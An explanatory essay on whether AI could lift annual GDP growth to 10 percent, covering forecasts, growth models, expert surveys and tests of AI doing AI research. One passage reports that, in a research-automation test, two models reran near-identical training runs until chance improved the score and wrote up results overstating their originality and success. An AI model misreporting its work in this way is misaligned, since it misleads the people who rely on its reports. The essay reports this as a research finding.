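# Could AI raise GDP growth to 10 percent a year, and how would we detect it early?

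## What would growth of 10 percent a year mean, and who expects it from AI?

Economic growth is an increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. It is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Counting only final goods and services excludes what firms buy to make other products, such as a baker's flour, so that nothing is counted twice. In the richest countries, GDP grows by about 2 percent a year after adjusting for inflation. Forecasts of the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) range from almost no change in that rate to growth fast enough to double the economy every two or three years. Growth of 10 percent a year lies between these extremes, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has repeatedly cited that figure.

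### The basic measures

Nominal GDP values output at current prices, while real GDP removes the effect of price changes. If nominal GDP rises by 5 percent and prices rise by 3 percent, real GDP has grown by about 2 percent. Growth rates here are real unless otherwise noted. GDP per person is total GDP divided by population. The distinction matters because total GDP can rise simply because the population grows. Labour productivity is output per hour worked.

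Workers produce more per hour when they have more equipment, but also when someone finds a better way to use the equipment they have. To separate the two, economists split growth into three parts:

GDP growth = capital share × growth of capital + labour share × growth of labour + TFP growth

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software, and the labour share is the rest. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the GDP growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Suppose the capital share is 0.4, the capital stock grows by 3 percent and hours worked grow by 1 percent. Capital then contributes 1.2 percentage points to GDP growth and labour contributes 0.6. If GDP grows by 2.8 percent, TFP growth is 1 percent. Recent US figures are close to these. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger,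 Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts average GDP growth at 2.4 percent, labour productivity growth at 1.9 percent, TFP growth at 1.0 percent and the labour share at about 55 percent.

Arguments about AI also depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. A baker can use margarine in place of butter, and if the elasticity between them is above one, margarine takes a growing share of the ingredient bill as it gets cheaper. Flour cannot replace an oven, so the elasticity between those two is below one. As flour gets cheaper, oven space still limits the number of loaves, and a growing share of the baker's spending goes on ovens. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether cheap machine work can replace other inputs, as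 margarine replaces butter, or will be limited by them, as flour is limited by oven space.

### Doubling times, one-off gains and explosive growth

An economy that grows at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Over time, small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in the size of the economy.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
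|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

A decade at 10 percent would bring as much growth as 48 years at 2 percent.

A new technology can raise the level of GDP once or raise its growth rate permanently, and forecasts often confuse the two. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) summarises a 2023 example by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth. After that, the economy stays 18 percent larger but grows at its old rate. For growth to stay higher, AI must also speed up innovation, and Baily and colleagues add one percentage point a year indefinitely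 for this effect. If productivity would grow 1.5 percent a year without AI, output after 20 years is about 1.35 times its starting level without AI, 1.6 times with the one-off gain and 1.9 times with both effects.

A one-off gain from AI could hold growth at 10 percent a year for a decade, before growth fell back to 2 percent, only if it made the economy more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been.

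Growth of 10 percent a year is well below explosive growth as the term is used in the literature. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy set the threshold at more than 30 percent a year for gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that no country has sustained such a pace, not even a poor one copying the technology of richer ones. After ten years, an economy growing at 30 percent would be about five times as large as one growing at 10 percent. Even 10 percent would be a sharp break for countries at the technological frontier, where, according to Davidson, GDP per person has grown at a steady rate for 150 years.

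### What AI developers expect

Amodei gave his forecast most plainly in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the economy could not possibly grow as fast as the industry's computing power, which was tripling every year, but "we may get 10-20% per year growth in the economy". He traced the figure to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is more guarded. In the extracts collected by the website AI for Less Suffering, growth of 20 percent is a "dream scenario" in a passage on economic development and poverty. Poor countries can grow by catching up, so hoping for such growth there is a weaker claim than forecasting it for the United States.

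Amodei's growth estimates have varied. When the businessman John Collison interviewed him in August 2025 for *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Collison cited 10 percent as a figure Amodei had already used. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei spoke of 5 to 10 percent growth together with 10 percent unemployment, according to a news report that Slashdot carried. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* says that an essay Amodei wrote that month raises the possibility of sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* attributes a range of 10 to 15 percent to him. These are rough judgements, and he offers no model that supports one figure over another. His company also stands to gain if investors share them.

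In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei argues that an AI able to do most cognitive tasks far better than people would speed up science, technology and the running of firms, and would also help to build better AI. Speaking to Patel, he was confident about how fast the technology would improve. He gave even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and at least a 95 percent chance that it would within ten. He was much less sure how fast the economy would take it up. Large revenues might follow the technology by one or two years, or conceivably five, because a new drug, for example, would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but with limits.

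Others in the field have described faster growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets this scenario beside much lower ones. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The phrase could mean growth of 15 percent a year, which would double the economy twice within the decade, although OODA Loop equates it with 100 percent a year.

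A person can expect very powerful AI without expecting a long boom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks growth will most likely stay at about 5 percent until AI kills everyone.

### What economists' models give

Cunningham's draft table from November 2025 collects 14 published estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth. They range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points from GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. Most of the others are close together. They include 0.15 points from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania; 0.2 for Europe from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study; 0.4 to 1.3 for the economies most exposed to AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. The table lists 2.8 points for Baily and colleagues, but that figure applies only to the first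 decade because it adds their one-off gain to their lasting one.

The entries use different measures. Acemoglu's is TFP growth, the OECD's is labour productivity growth, and GATE's is growth of world output. The two largest, GATE's 30 percent and the 18 percent that Korinek and Donghyun Suh obtain when machines take over all tasks within 20 years, are total growth rates rather than additions to growth. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

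Raising growth from 2 to 10 percent takes about 8 extra points, and the table has no entry between 2.8 and 18. Economists who model AI as a tool that cuts the cost of some tasks get a few extra points at most. Those who model it as a replacement for nearly all human work get growth well above 10 percent. A forecast of 10 percent therefore seems to need something in between, either very broad automation that other parts of the economy hold back or automation that is still under way.

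### What the surveys found

Karger and colleagues asked people for numbers directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate prediction, and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast average US growth for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049, first on their own expectations and then under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

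- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI does almost all five-day programming jobs, semi-autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells, and robotaxis drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, shrinks years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

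The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents judge how quickly people would adopt it. An ability counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability.

| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| AI specialists, 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
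| Public, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists, 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Public, 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the groups' median forecasts of annual growth without a scenario were 2.4 to 2.5 percent for the first period and 2.5 to 3.0 percent for the second. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their median forecast under that scenario was still below the 4.1 percent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. To explain their forecasts, they cited the decades that electricity and computers took to spread, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever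 has.

Under the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI specialists gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more for annual growth in 2045–2049. A quarter of the economists put theirs at 4.5 percent or more.

Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, so the forecasts may not be representative. Reweighting the economists by experience and region changed the results little, however. Karger and colleagues also displayed past growth rates prominently on the survey pages, and they acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts towards those rates.

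The Financial Times polled 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States in October 2026. According to UDN's *金融時報調查*, a Taiwanese news report on the results, 54 percent expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all members of the G20 group of large economies within ten years. The report gives no growth rate, and "significantly" may mean far less than 10 percent a year. The World Bank expects global productivity to grow only about 0.8 percent a year this decade without a major technological change, so even an extra half a percentage point would be a large improvement.

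### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

Forecasters can disagree because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Cunningham thinks the first reason explains most of the spread in forecasts: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His table partly supports him. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect a small fraction of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume it will perform all tasks within twenty, so it is unsurprising that their results are far apart.

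Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after dividing the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into its sources. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84 percent, disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16 percent, and disagreement about which scenario would arrive for only 0.3 percent. They concede that the economists may have pictured different AI under the same scenario label, in which case some of the 16 percent would belong with disagreement about which scenario would arrive.

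The result also depends on who answered. Most of these economists expect growth to differ by little more than a percentage point between slow and rapid AI progress, so their views on which is coming can hardly affect their forecasts. Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters. One expects 8 percent growth if AI progress is rapid and gives that a 40 percent chance, while the other expects 6 percent and gives it a 10 percent chance. Both expect growth of about 2 percent otherwise. Between these two, disagreement about AI counts for more than three times as much as disagreement about the economy. Cunningham may therefore well be right about people who think that powerful AI would transform growth.

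Amodei and the median economist disagree about growth even when they assume similar AI. The rapid scenario comes close to the AI that Amodei expects, but economists who assumed it gave a median forecast of 3.5 percent annual growth for mid-century, while he suggests 10 to 20 percent. Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy disagreed in a similar way in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk. Both assumed that AI would automate the vast majority of human tasks, but Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

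Better AI may not by itself settle the disagreement about growth. In February 2026 a separate panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey. But the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 under that scenario was only 3.0 percent, slightly less than the main survey's 3.3 percent.

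## How could AI raise growth to 10 percent?

AI could raise growth in three ways. It could replace workers, so that a country could build its labour force as it now builds machines. It could do research, which would speed up technological progress. Or it could take over a large share of existing work within a few years, which would cause a steep one-time rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu set out a version of each argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They conclude that if AI can do nearly all human work, growth of 30 percent a year at some point this century is about as likely as not. Growth of 10 percent would require less, and we can use the paper's equations to work out how much less.

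### Building workers

An economy today cannot grow quickly for long just by saving more. Suppose output depends on capital and labour as follows:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 23 percent, because the new machines have no new people to run them. Each further dollar of capital adds less than the one before. Eventually most investment goes toward replacing what wears out.

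Now suppose that firms can buy workers. An AI system able to do everything a person does costs c dollars to build, so investment can raise L as well as K. An economy that doubles its machines and its AI workers together doubles its output, since the two exponents add up to one. The diminishing returns have gone. Output per dollar of capital stays the same however much capital there is, and the growth rate becomes:

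growth = saving rate × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Capital here includes the AI workers. If the economy saves 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year to wear and obsolescence, growth of 10 percent requires $0.60 of yearly output per dollar of capital, because 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.10. Erdil and Besiroglu put US capital at about $70 trillion in 2019 and GDP at $20 trillion, a ratio of 0.29. At that ratio, the same saving rate makes capital grow by 2.1 percent a year. To reach 10 percent, the economy would have to produce about twice as much output per dollar of capital as it does now, or save about half its output.

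Cheap AI workers would raise the ratio. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate A from the 2019 figures and assume that 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers, which is the split that gives the fastest long-run growth. Before depreciation, this yields:

growth ≈ 1262 × saving rate ÷ c^0.7

Their condition for 30 percent growth, which follows from this formula, is that c must be no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. With 25 percent saving, the limit is about $21,000 per AI worker for 30 percent growth and about $100,000 for 10 percent growth.

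These limits leave out depreciation, which is high for computing hardware. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for Epoch AI's growth model, puts it at around 30 percent a year. The table applies the formula with depreciation included.

| Yearly depreciation (25 percent saving) | Highest cost per AI worker for 10% growth | Highest cost per AI worker for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $21,000 |
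| 5% on all capital | $56,000 | $17,000 |
| 30% on AI workers, 5% on other capital | $19,000 | $9,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu base their estimate of an AI worker's cost on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2023 cost about $30,000 and, at realistic rates of use, did 1.6 times that many. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the chip capacity for one worker would therefore cost about $19,000, and electricity over three years would cost about as much again. They arrive at $15,000 per worker, but this is a yearly cost because they spread the cost of the chip and its power over three years of use, whereas c in the formula is the upfront cost of building the worker.

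On these numbers, 10 percent growth is easily achievable if AI workers last as long as ordinary capital, but only just achievable if they become obsolete as fast as chips do. The estimate of c could also be much too high or too low. High estimates of the brain's computing are ten times larger, which would raise the cost to $150,000 per worker and reduce growth before depreciation to 7.5 percent. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. AI software might also be more efficient than the brain, and a firm can copy its best AI worker, unlike its best employee.

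The calculation leaves out the cost of the robots that AI would need to do physical work. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000. In jobs that need one, that alone would use up the whole allowance for 10 percent growth, though mass production would presumably cut the price. The calculation also assumes a fixed price for chips, but a rush to build hundreds of millions of AI workers would raise it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million such workers at most, fewer than the number of people employed in the United States.

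Another objection, which Erdil and Besiroglu accept in part, is that without new products people could find it difficult to use so much more output. Doubling a country's human population doubles its consumers along with its workers, so the economy can make more of what it already makes, but doubling the number of AI workers adds no human consumers, so each person has to find a use for twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people live far below the standard of the richest residents of their own country, so output per person could rise a long way with existing technology. This seems a good answer for a decade or two of 10 percent growth, because output per person would rise about sevenfold in twenty years and many people already live on seven times the average income.

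The most important assumption is that an AI worker can do *everything* a person does. If some jobs still need people, the number of people again limits output, and diminishing returns set in again.

### Producing ideas

More workers and machines leave the level of technology, A, where it was. If AI can also do research, A rises too. Economists commonly describe the link with this equation:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^φ

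R is the amount of research, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly additional research speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. When φ is positive, growth keeps slowing if the number of researchers stays fixed.

For technology to grow at a steady rate, the top of the fraction must rise as fast as the bottom. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of research, and A^φ at φ times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives:

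steady growth of A = (λ ÷ φ) × growth of R

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who put the ratio λ ÷ φ at about 0.32 for the US economy. At that ratio, research must grow by about 3 percent a year for TFP to grow by 1 percent a year, the recent US figure.

Adding 8 percentage points to TFP growth would take 8 ÷ 0.32, or 25 extra points of research growth every year. Adding 8 points to GDP growth would take less, because better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again. In the long run, each point of TFP growth brings about 1.4 points of GDP growth, so 8 extra points of GDP growth need 5.6 extra points of TFP growth and about 17.5 extra points of research growth. No country could train scientists that fast for long, but AI researchers might multiply at that rate because a company can copy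 them.

The research workforce would have to keep growing quickly to sustain fast TFP growth. If λ is 1, ten times the research produces ten times the rate of progress at a given level of technology, so a sudden tenfold increase in research would lift TFP growth from 1 percent to 10 percent at once. But the remaining problems would soon become harder, and if research went back to growing by 3 percent a year, TFP growth would fall by half in less than four years. If research instead grew steadily by 28 percent a year, TFP growth would eventually reach 9 percent, but it would take more than seven years to reach even half that rate, and the early figures would look much as if AI had failed to raise growth.

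So far the amount of research has been set outside the model. Feedback arises when the economy's output pays for research. Suppose output rises by 1 percent and the economy invests the same share of it in each input as before. It then buys 1 percent more research, which eventually raises technology by 0.32 percent, and 1 percent more of every other input that money can buy, which raises output by d percent. If 0.32 + d is more than one, each round of growth is larger than the last and growth speeds up. Below one, the rounds shrink and the feedback fades.

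Today money can buy more capital but not more people, so d is about 0.3. The sum is then 0.62, and long-run growth depends on how fast the human workforce grows. If AI workers could replace people completely, d would be 1, the sum would be 1.32, and growth would keep accelerating until something outside the equation stopped it. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the turning point is at d = 0.68. To reach it with the exponents used above, AI would have to be able to do the work that earns about 54 percent of all wages. That figure assumes different kinds of work can replace one another moderately well, and it rises if the remaining human jobs limit total output.

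Erdil and Besiroglu regard the research feedback as relatively strong evidence for fast growth, partly because the same theory fits the long history of population and ideas. They concede that institutions may matter more than they do in the theory, and that any such forecast extends a model well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. The 0.32 is also an economy-wide average estimated from human research, and nobody knows whether AI researchers would find ideas at the same rate.

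### How much AI research AI can do

A narrower feedback could operate inside AI companies. Better AI software lets the same computers run more capable AI researchers, who might improve the software again. Progress in software depends on how many experiments a company can run and on how well it chooses them. If S stands for the efficiency of AI software, and the skill of choosing experiments rises in proportion to S^m, then with a fixed number of experiments:

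growth rate of S = constant × S^m ÷ S^β

The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find, as φ did for the whole economy. Software progress accelerates if m is larger than β and slows if m is smaller. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates from current data that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and he says the data are poor.

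*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments, bears directly on m. According to a Brazilian news report, Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), twenty models each received eight problems from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile instructions. Each model proposed experiments, a standard coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results and proposed more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of 24 human specialists with less than half the computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt.

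Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 5 months. Before that it had doubled every 14 months. The quality of the final result doubled only every 14.6 months. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data, and the problems had quick answers that were easy to check. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, whereas a working researcher has to decide which problems are worth the effort. According to Exame, the result nevertheless helped persuade Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark to move his forecast for AI that can train its own successor from 2028 to 2027.

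AI has done less well in tests of whole research projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way of training AI. They compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, or 35 percent on a generous reading. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how original and successful the results were.

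Tests of newer models showed that a lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra's training data apparently included the human method, and the model scored higher than the others but still fell short of the original. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

An experiment from July 2026 found a similar pattern. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, a $3,000 budget for running the models, and additional computing. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents read the literature, set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without help. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had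 kept working on unpromising ideas even when their own review tools pointed out the problems, and each had spent less than half its budget. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most earlier tests missed such weaknesses because they used only tasks with easily verified answers.

Other tests had similar results. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. When the company Prime Intellect let several models run their own research, the models differed greatly in skill, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026, five models given 12 hours fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine learning research problems.

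Growth depends on how fast the total amount of effective research rises, and AI can raise that total long before it can do a whole project alone. If AI does the engineering and runs the experiments, each human researcher gets through more work. But the supply of good human judgement then limits further gains, so the result is closer to a one-off jump in R than to the steady growth that the equation requires. Epoch AI has begun to track the remaining human share by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Even complete automation of AI research would not produce new drugs or building methods by itself, because other fields need their own experiments, many of which are slower.

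### Automating many tasks within a few years

A one-off gain from AI could also keep growth at 10 percent for a time. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year, doing so for N years requires a total gain of:

(1.10 ÷ 1.02)^N

This comes to about 1.5 times over five years and 4.5 times over twenty. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could bring much larger gains. If people still do a tenth of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, their weak-links formula gives a hundredfold rise in output. A rise that large could sustain 10 percent growth for sixty years.

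The hundredfold figure assumes that AI can do practically unlimited amounts of every automated task. If AI added only nine times the existing human effort, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than the other two because nobody has good evidence on what share of tasks AI will leave to people, and because the change might take a long time.

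The GATE model puts dates on the change by working out how fast AI would spread through the economy. It has three linked parts:

- **AI development.** Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Both research equations have the form given above, with ceilings on how far efficiency can rise. The result is a quantity of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in software. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly.
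- **Automation.** More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. If the span from the first noticeable effects to full automation covers five factors of ten, each tenfold increase automates another fifth of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. Whatever compute is not training new models runs "digital workers" on the tasks already automated.
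- **The economy.** People and digital workers perform labour tasks, which combine with capital and a fixed input such as land to produce output. Part of the output goes back into AI development, and the cycle repeats.

Tasks in GATE are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones AI cannot yet do limit total output. In the default settings, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and people whose tasks AI takes over move freely to the remaining tasks. An imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses all investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

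In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that, with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. It reaches 30 percent a year when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected fast growth only near full automation, but it usually came earlier, even when they made tasks much harder to substitute for one another.

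The speed of automation explains much of this result. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler formula, automating 30 percent of tasks at GATE's default elasticity makes output about 2.5 times as large. If that increase takes five years, it adds about 20 percentage points a year to growth. Over twelve years, it would be enough to hold growth at 10 percent, and over thirty years it adds only 3 points a year. Growth in an economy with 30 percent of its tasks automated therefore depends heavily on how quickly it automated them.

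Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's dates. Its default run predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. To slow growth in the model, they added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest too little; investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks; and workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other work. With all three in place, growth was still 12 percent when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and it passed 30 percent around full automation.

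That run is the closest these models come to forecasting 10 percent growth, but in it growth reaches 10 percent and keeps rising. Growth would stay near 10 percent only if automation stalled or slowed at about the right point.

GATE leaves out much that would lower its results. It does not model robots, the delay while firms learn to use a new technology, or companies with the market power to restrict supply, and it assumes that a lack of data never constrains AI. It also leaves out things that would raise its results, namely technological progress outside AI and rapid self-improvement of AI software on existing hardware. Potlogea and Ho were reluctant to keep adding obstacles, because a modeller who does so can eventually get any answer. They conclude that near-certainty is unjustified on either side of the debate.

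The model's investment figures are a clearer warning. They imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so in the model, speeding up full automation justifies enormous spending. Investment was still about 15 percent of world output when the model included cautious investors and the loss of research value to other firms. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why real investment is so much lower. Automation is fast in GATE because of that spending, and with a small fraction of it the same gains would take many more years.

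## What could keep growth far below 10 percent?

Forecasts of small gains from AI assume that it will cut costs in only a small part of the economy, that the work it cannot do will hold back everything else, or that laws, habits and customers' tastes will slow its use. Erdil and Besiroglu reply to objections of all these kinds, but they are defending the case for growth of 30 percent a year, so their numbers have to be reworked for 10 percent.

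### Acemoglu's estimate

The lowest estimate in Cunningham's table, 0.07 percentage points a year, comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses Hulten's theorem, which links savings on particular tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

gain in total productivity = affected share of GDP × average cost saving

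If bookkeeping makes up 1 percent of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10 percent, total productivity rises by 0.1 percent.

Acemoglu starts with the work that AI could do or speed up, which is about 20 percent of all work when weighted by pay. He assumes that within ten years firms will find AI profitable for 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of the total. On those tasks AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving is about 15 percent:

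0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

Productivity is therefore about 0.7 percent higher after ten years. Acemoglu then lowers the figure to about 0.5 percent, because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that AI can learn easily. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) explains that easy tasks, such as computing a tax return, have a clear test of success, while hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, do not. Acemoglu expects AI to do no better at the hard tasks than the average person it imitates.

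The result changes a great deal with larger inputs:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% × 23% × 15% | 0.7% |
| AI could do or speed up 60 percent of work | 60% × 23% × 15% | 2.1% |
| AI removes all labour costs on affected tasks | 20% × 23% × 55% | 2.5% |
| AI is profitable wherever it is usable | 20% × 100% × 15% | 3.0% |
| All three changes | 60% × 100% × 55% | 33% |

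The share of work affected matters most because it could rise more than twentyfold from 4.6 percent, while the saving could rise only about fourfold before no labour costs were left to cut. But the theorem is accurate only for small changes. An economy that cuts its costs by a third can use the freed resources to produce more, so its output could rise by about half. Over ten years, that would add roughly 4 percentage points a year to growth, half of the increase needed to reach 10 percent.

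At least two of these inputs are out of date because AI has improved. The 27 percent saving comes from experiments in which early language models assisted human workers. In the TasteVal experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 did one kind of research work at a cost about 97 percent lower than the specialists'. The 20 percent figure relies on ratings from 2023, before AI agents could run hundreds of experiments and write up the results unaided. The 23 percent figure comes from research on software that interprets images, so it was always a rough guide to language models. It is less clear that actual use of AI has passed that figure, since in May 2026 Shenk cited US Census Bureau data that put AI use below 10 percent in most sectors.

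Even economists using the same method disagree about the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, ten times his figure. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that he lists four ways AI could raise productivity, but his estimate covers only automation and help for workers on their existing tasks. It gives no weight to research done by AI, on which much of the case for fast growth depends.

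### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the reasoning about flour and oven space to the whole economy. If AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − x))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here x is the share of all costs that went to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below one. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is one and the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 − x). Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so at that elasticity unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent.

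A decade of 10 percent growth instead of 2 percent would make output (1.10 ÷ 1.02)^10, or 2.13, times as large as it would otherwise have been. If tasks that account for a share x of all costs became free, output would be multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − x). To reach 2.13, tasks that account for 53 percent of all costs would have to become nearly free within ten years. Jones and Tonetti put the cognitive work that a person could do remotely at about a third of GDP. Making all of it free would raise output by half, enough for about five years of 10 percent growth.

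The 53 percent figure depends on σ and on the assumption that the workers and equipment AI replaces do nothing else. Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that the replaced workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, which changes the exponent to 1 ÷ (1 − σ).

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Share of costs that must become free if replaced workers and equipment stay idle | Share if they move to other tasks |
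|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 83% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 17% |

So 1 ÷ (1 − x) is an upper limit only if σ is 0.5 or less and replaced workers and equipment stay idle. If they all move to other work, it is the smallest possible gain. The actual gain over a single decade probably lies between the two columns, because a programmer can retrain as a nurse, but that takes time.

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 and consider values below about a third implausible. But those estimates measure substitution between capital and labour. When machines get cheaper, firms buy more of them for tasks already automated and also automate new tasks. Capital and labour can therefore replace each other more readily than one task can replace another, so the right value of σ may be lower than the cited range.

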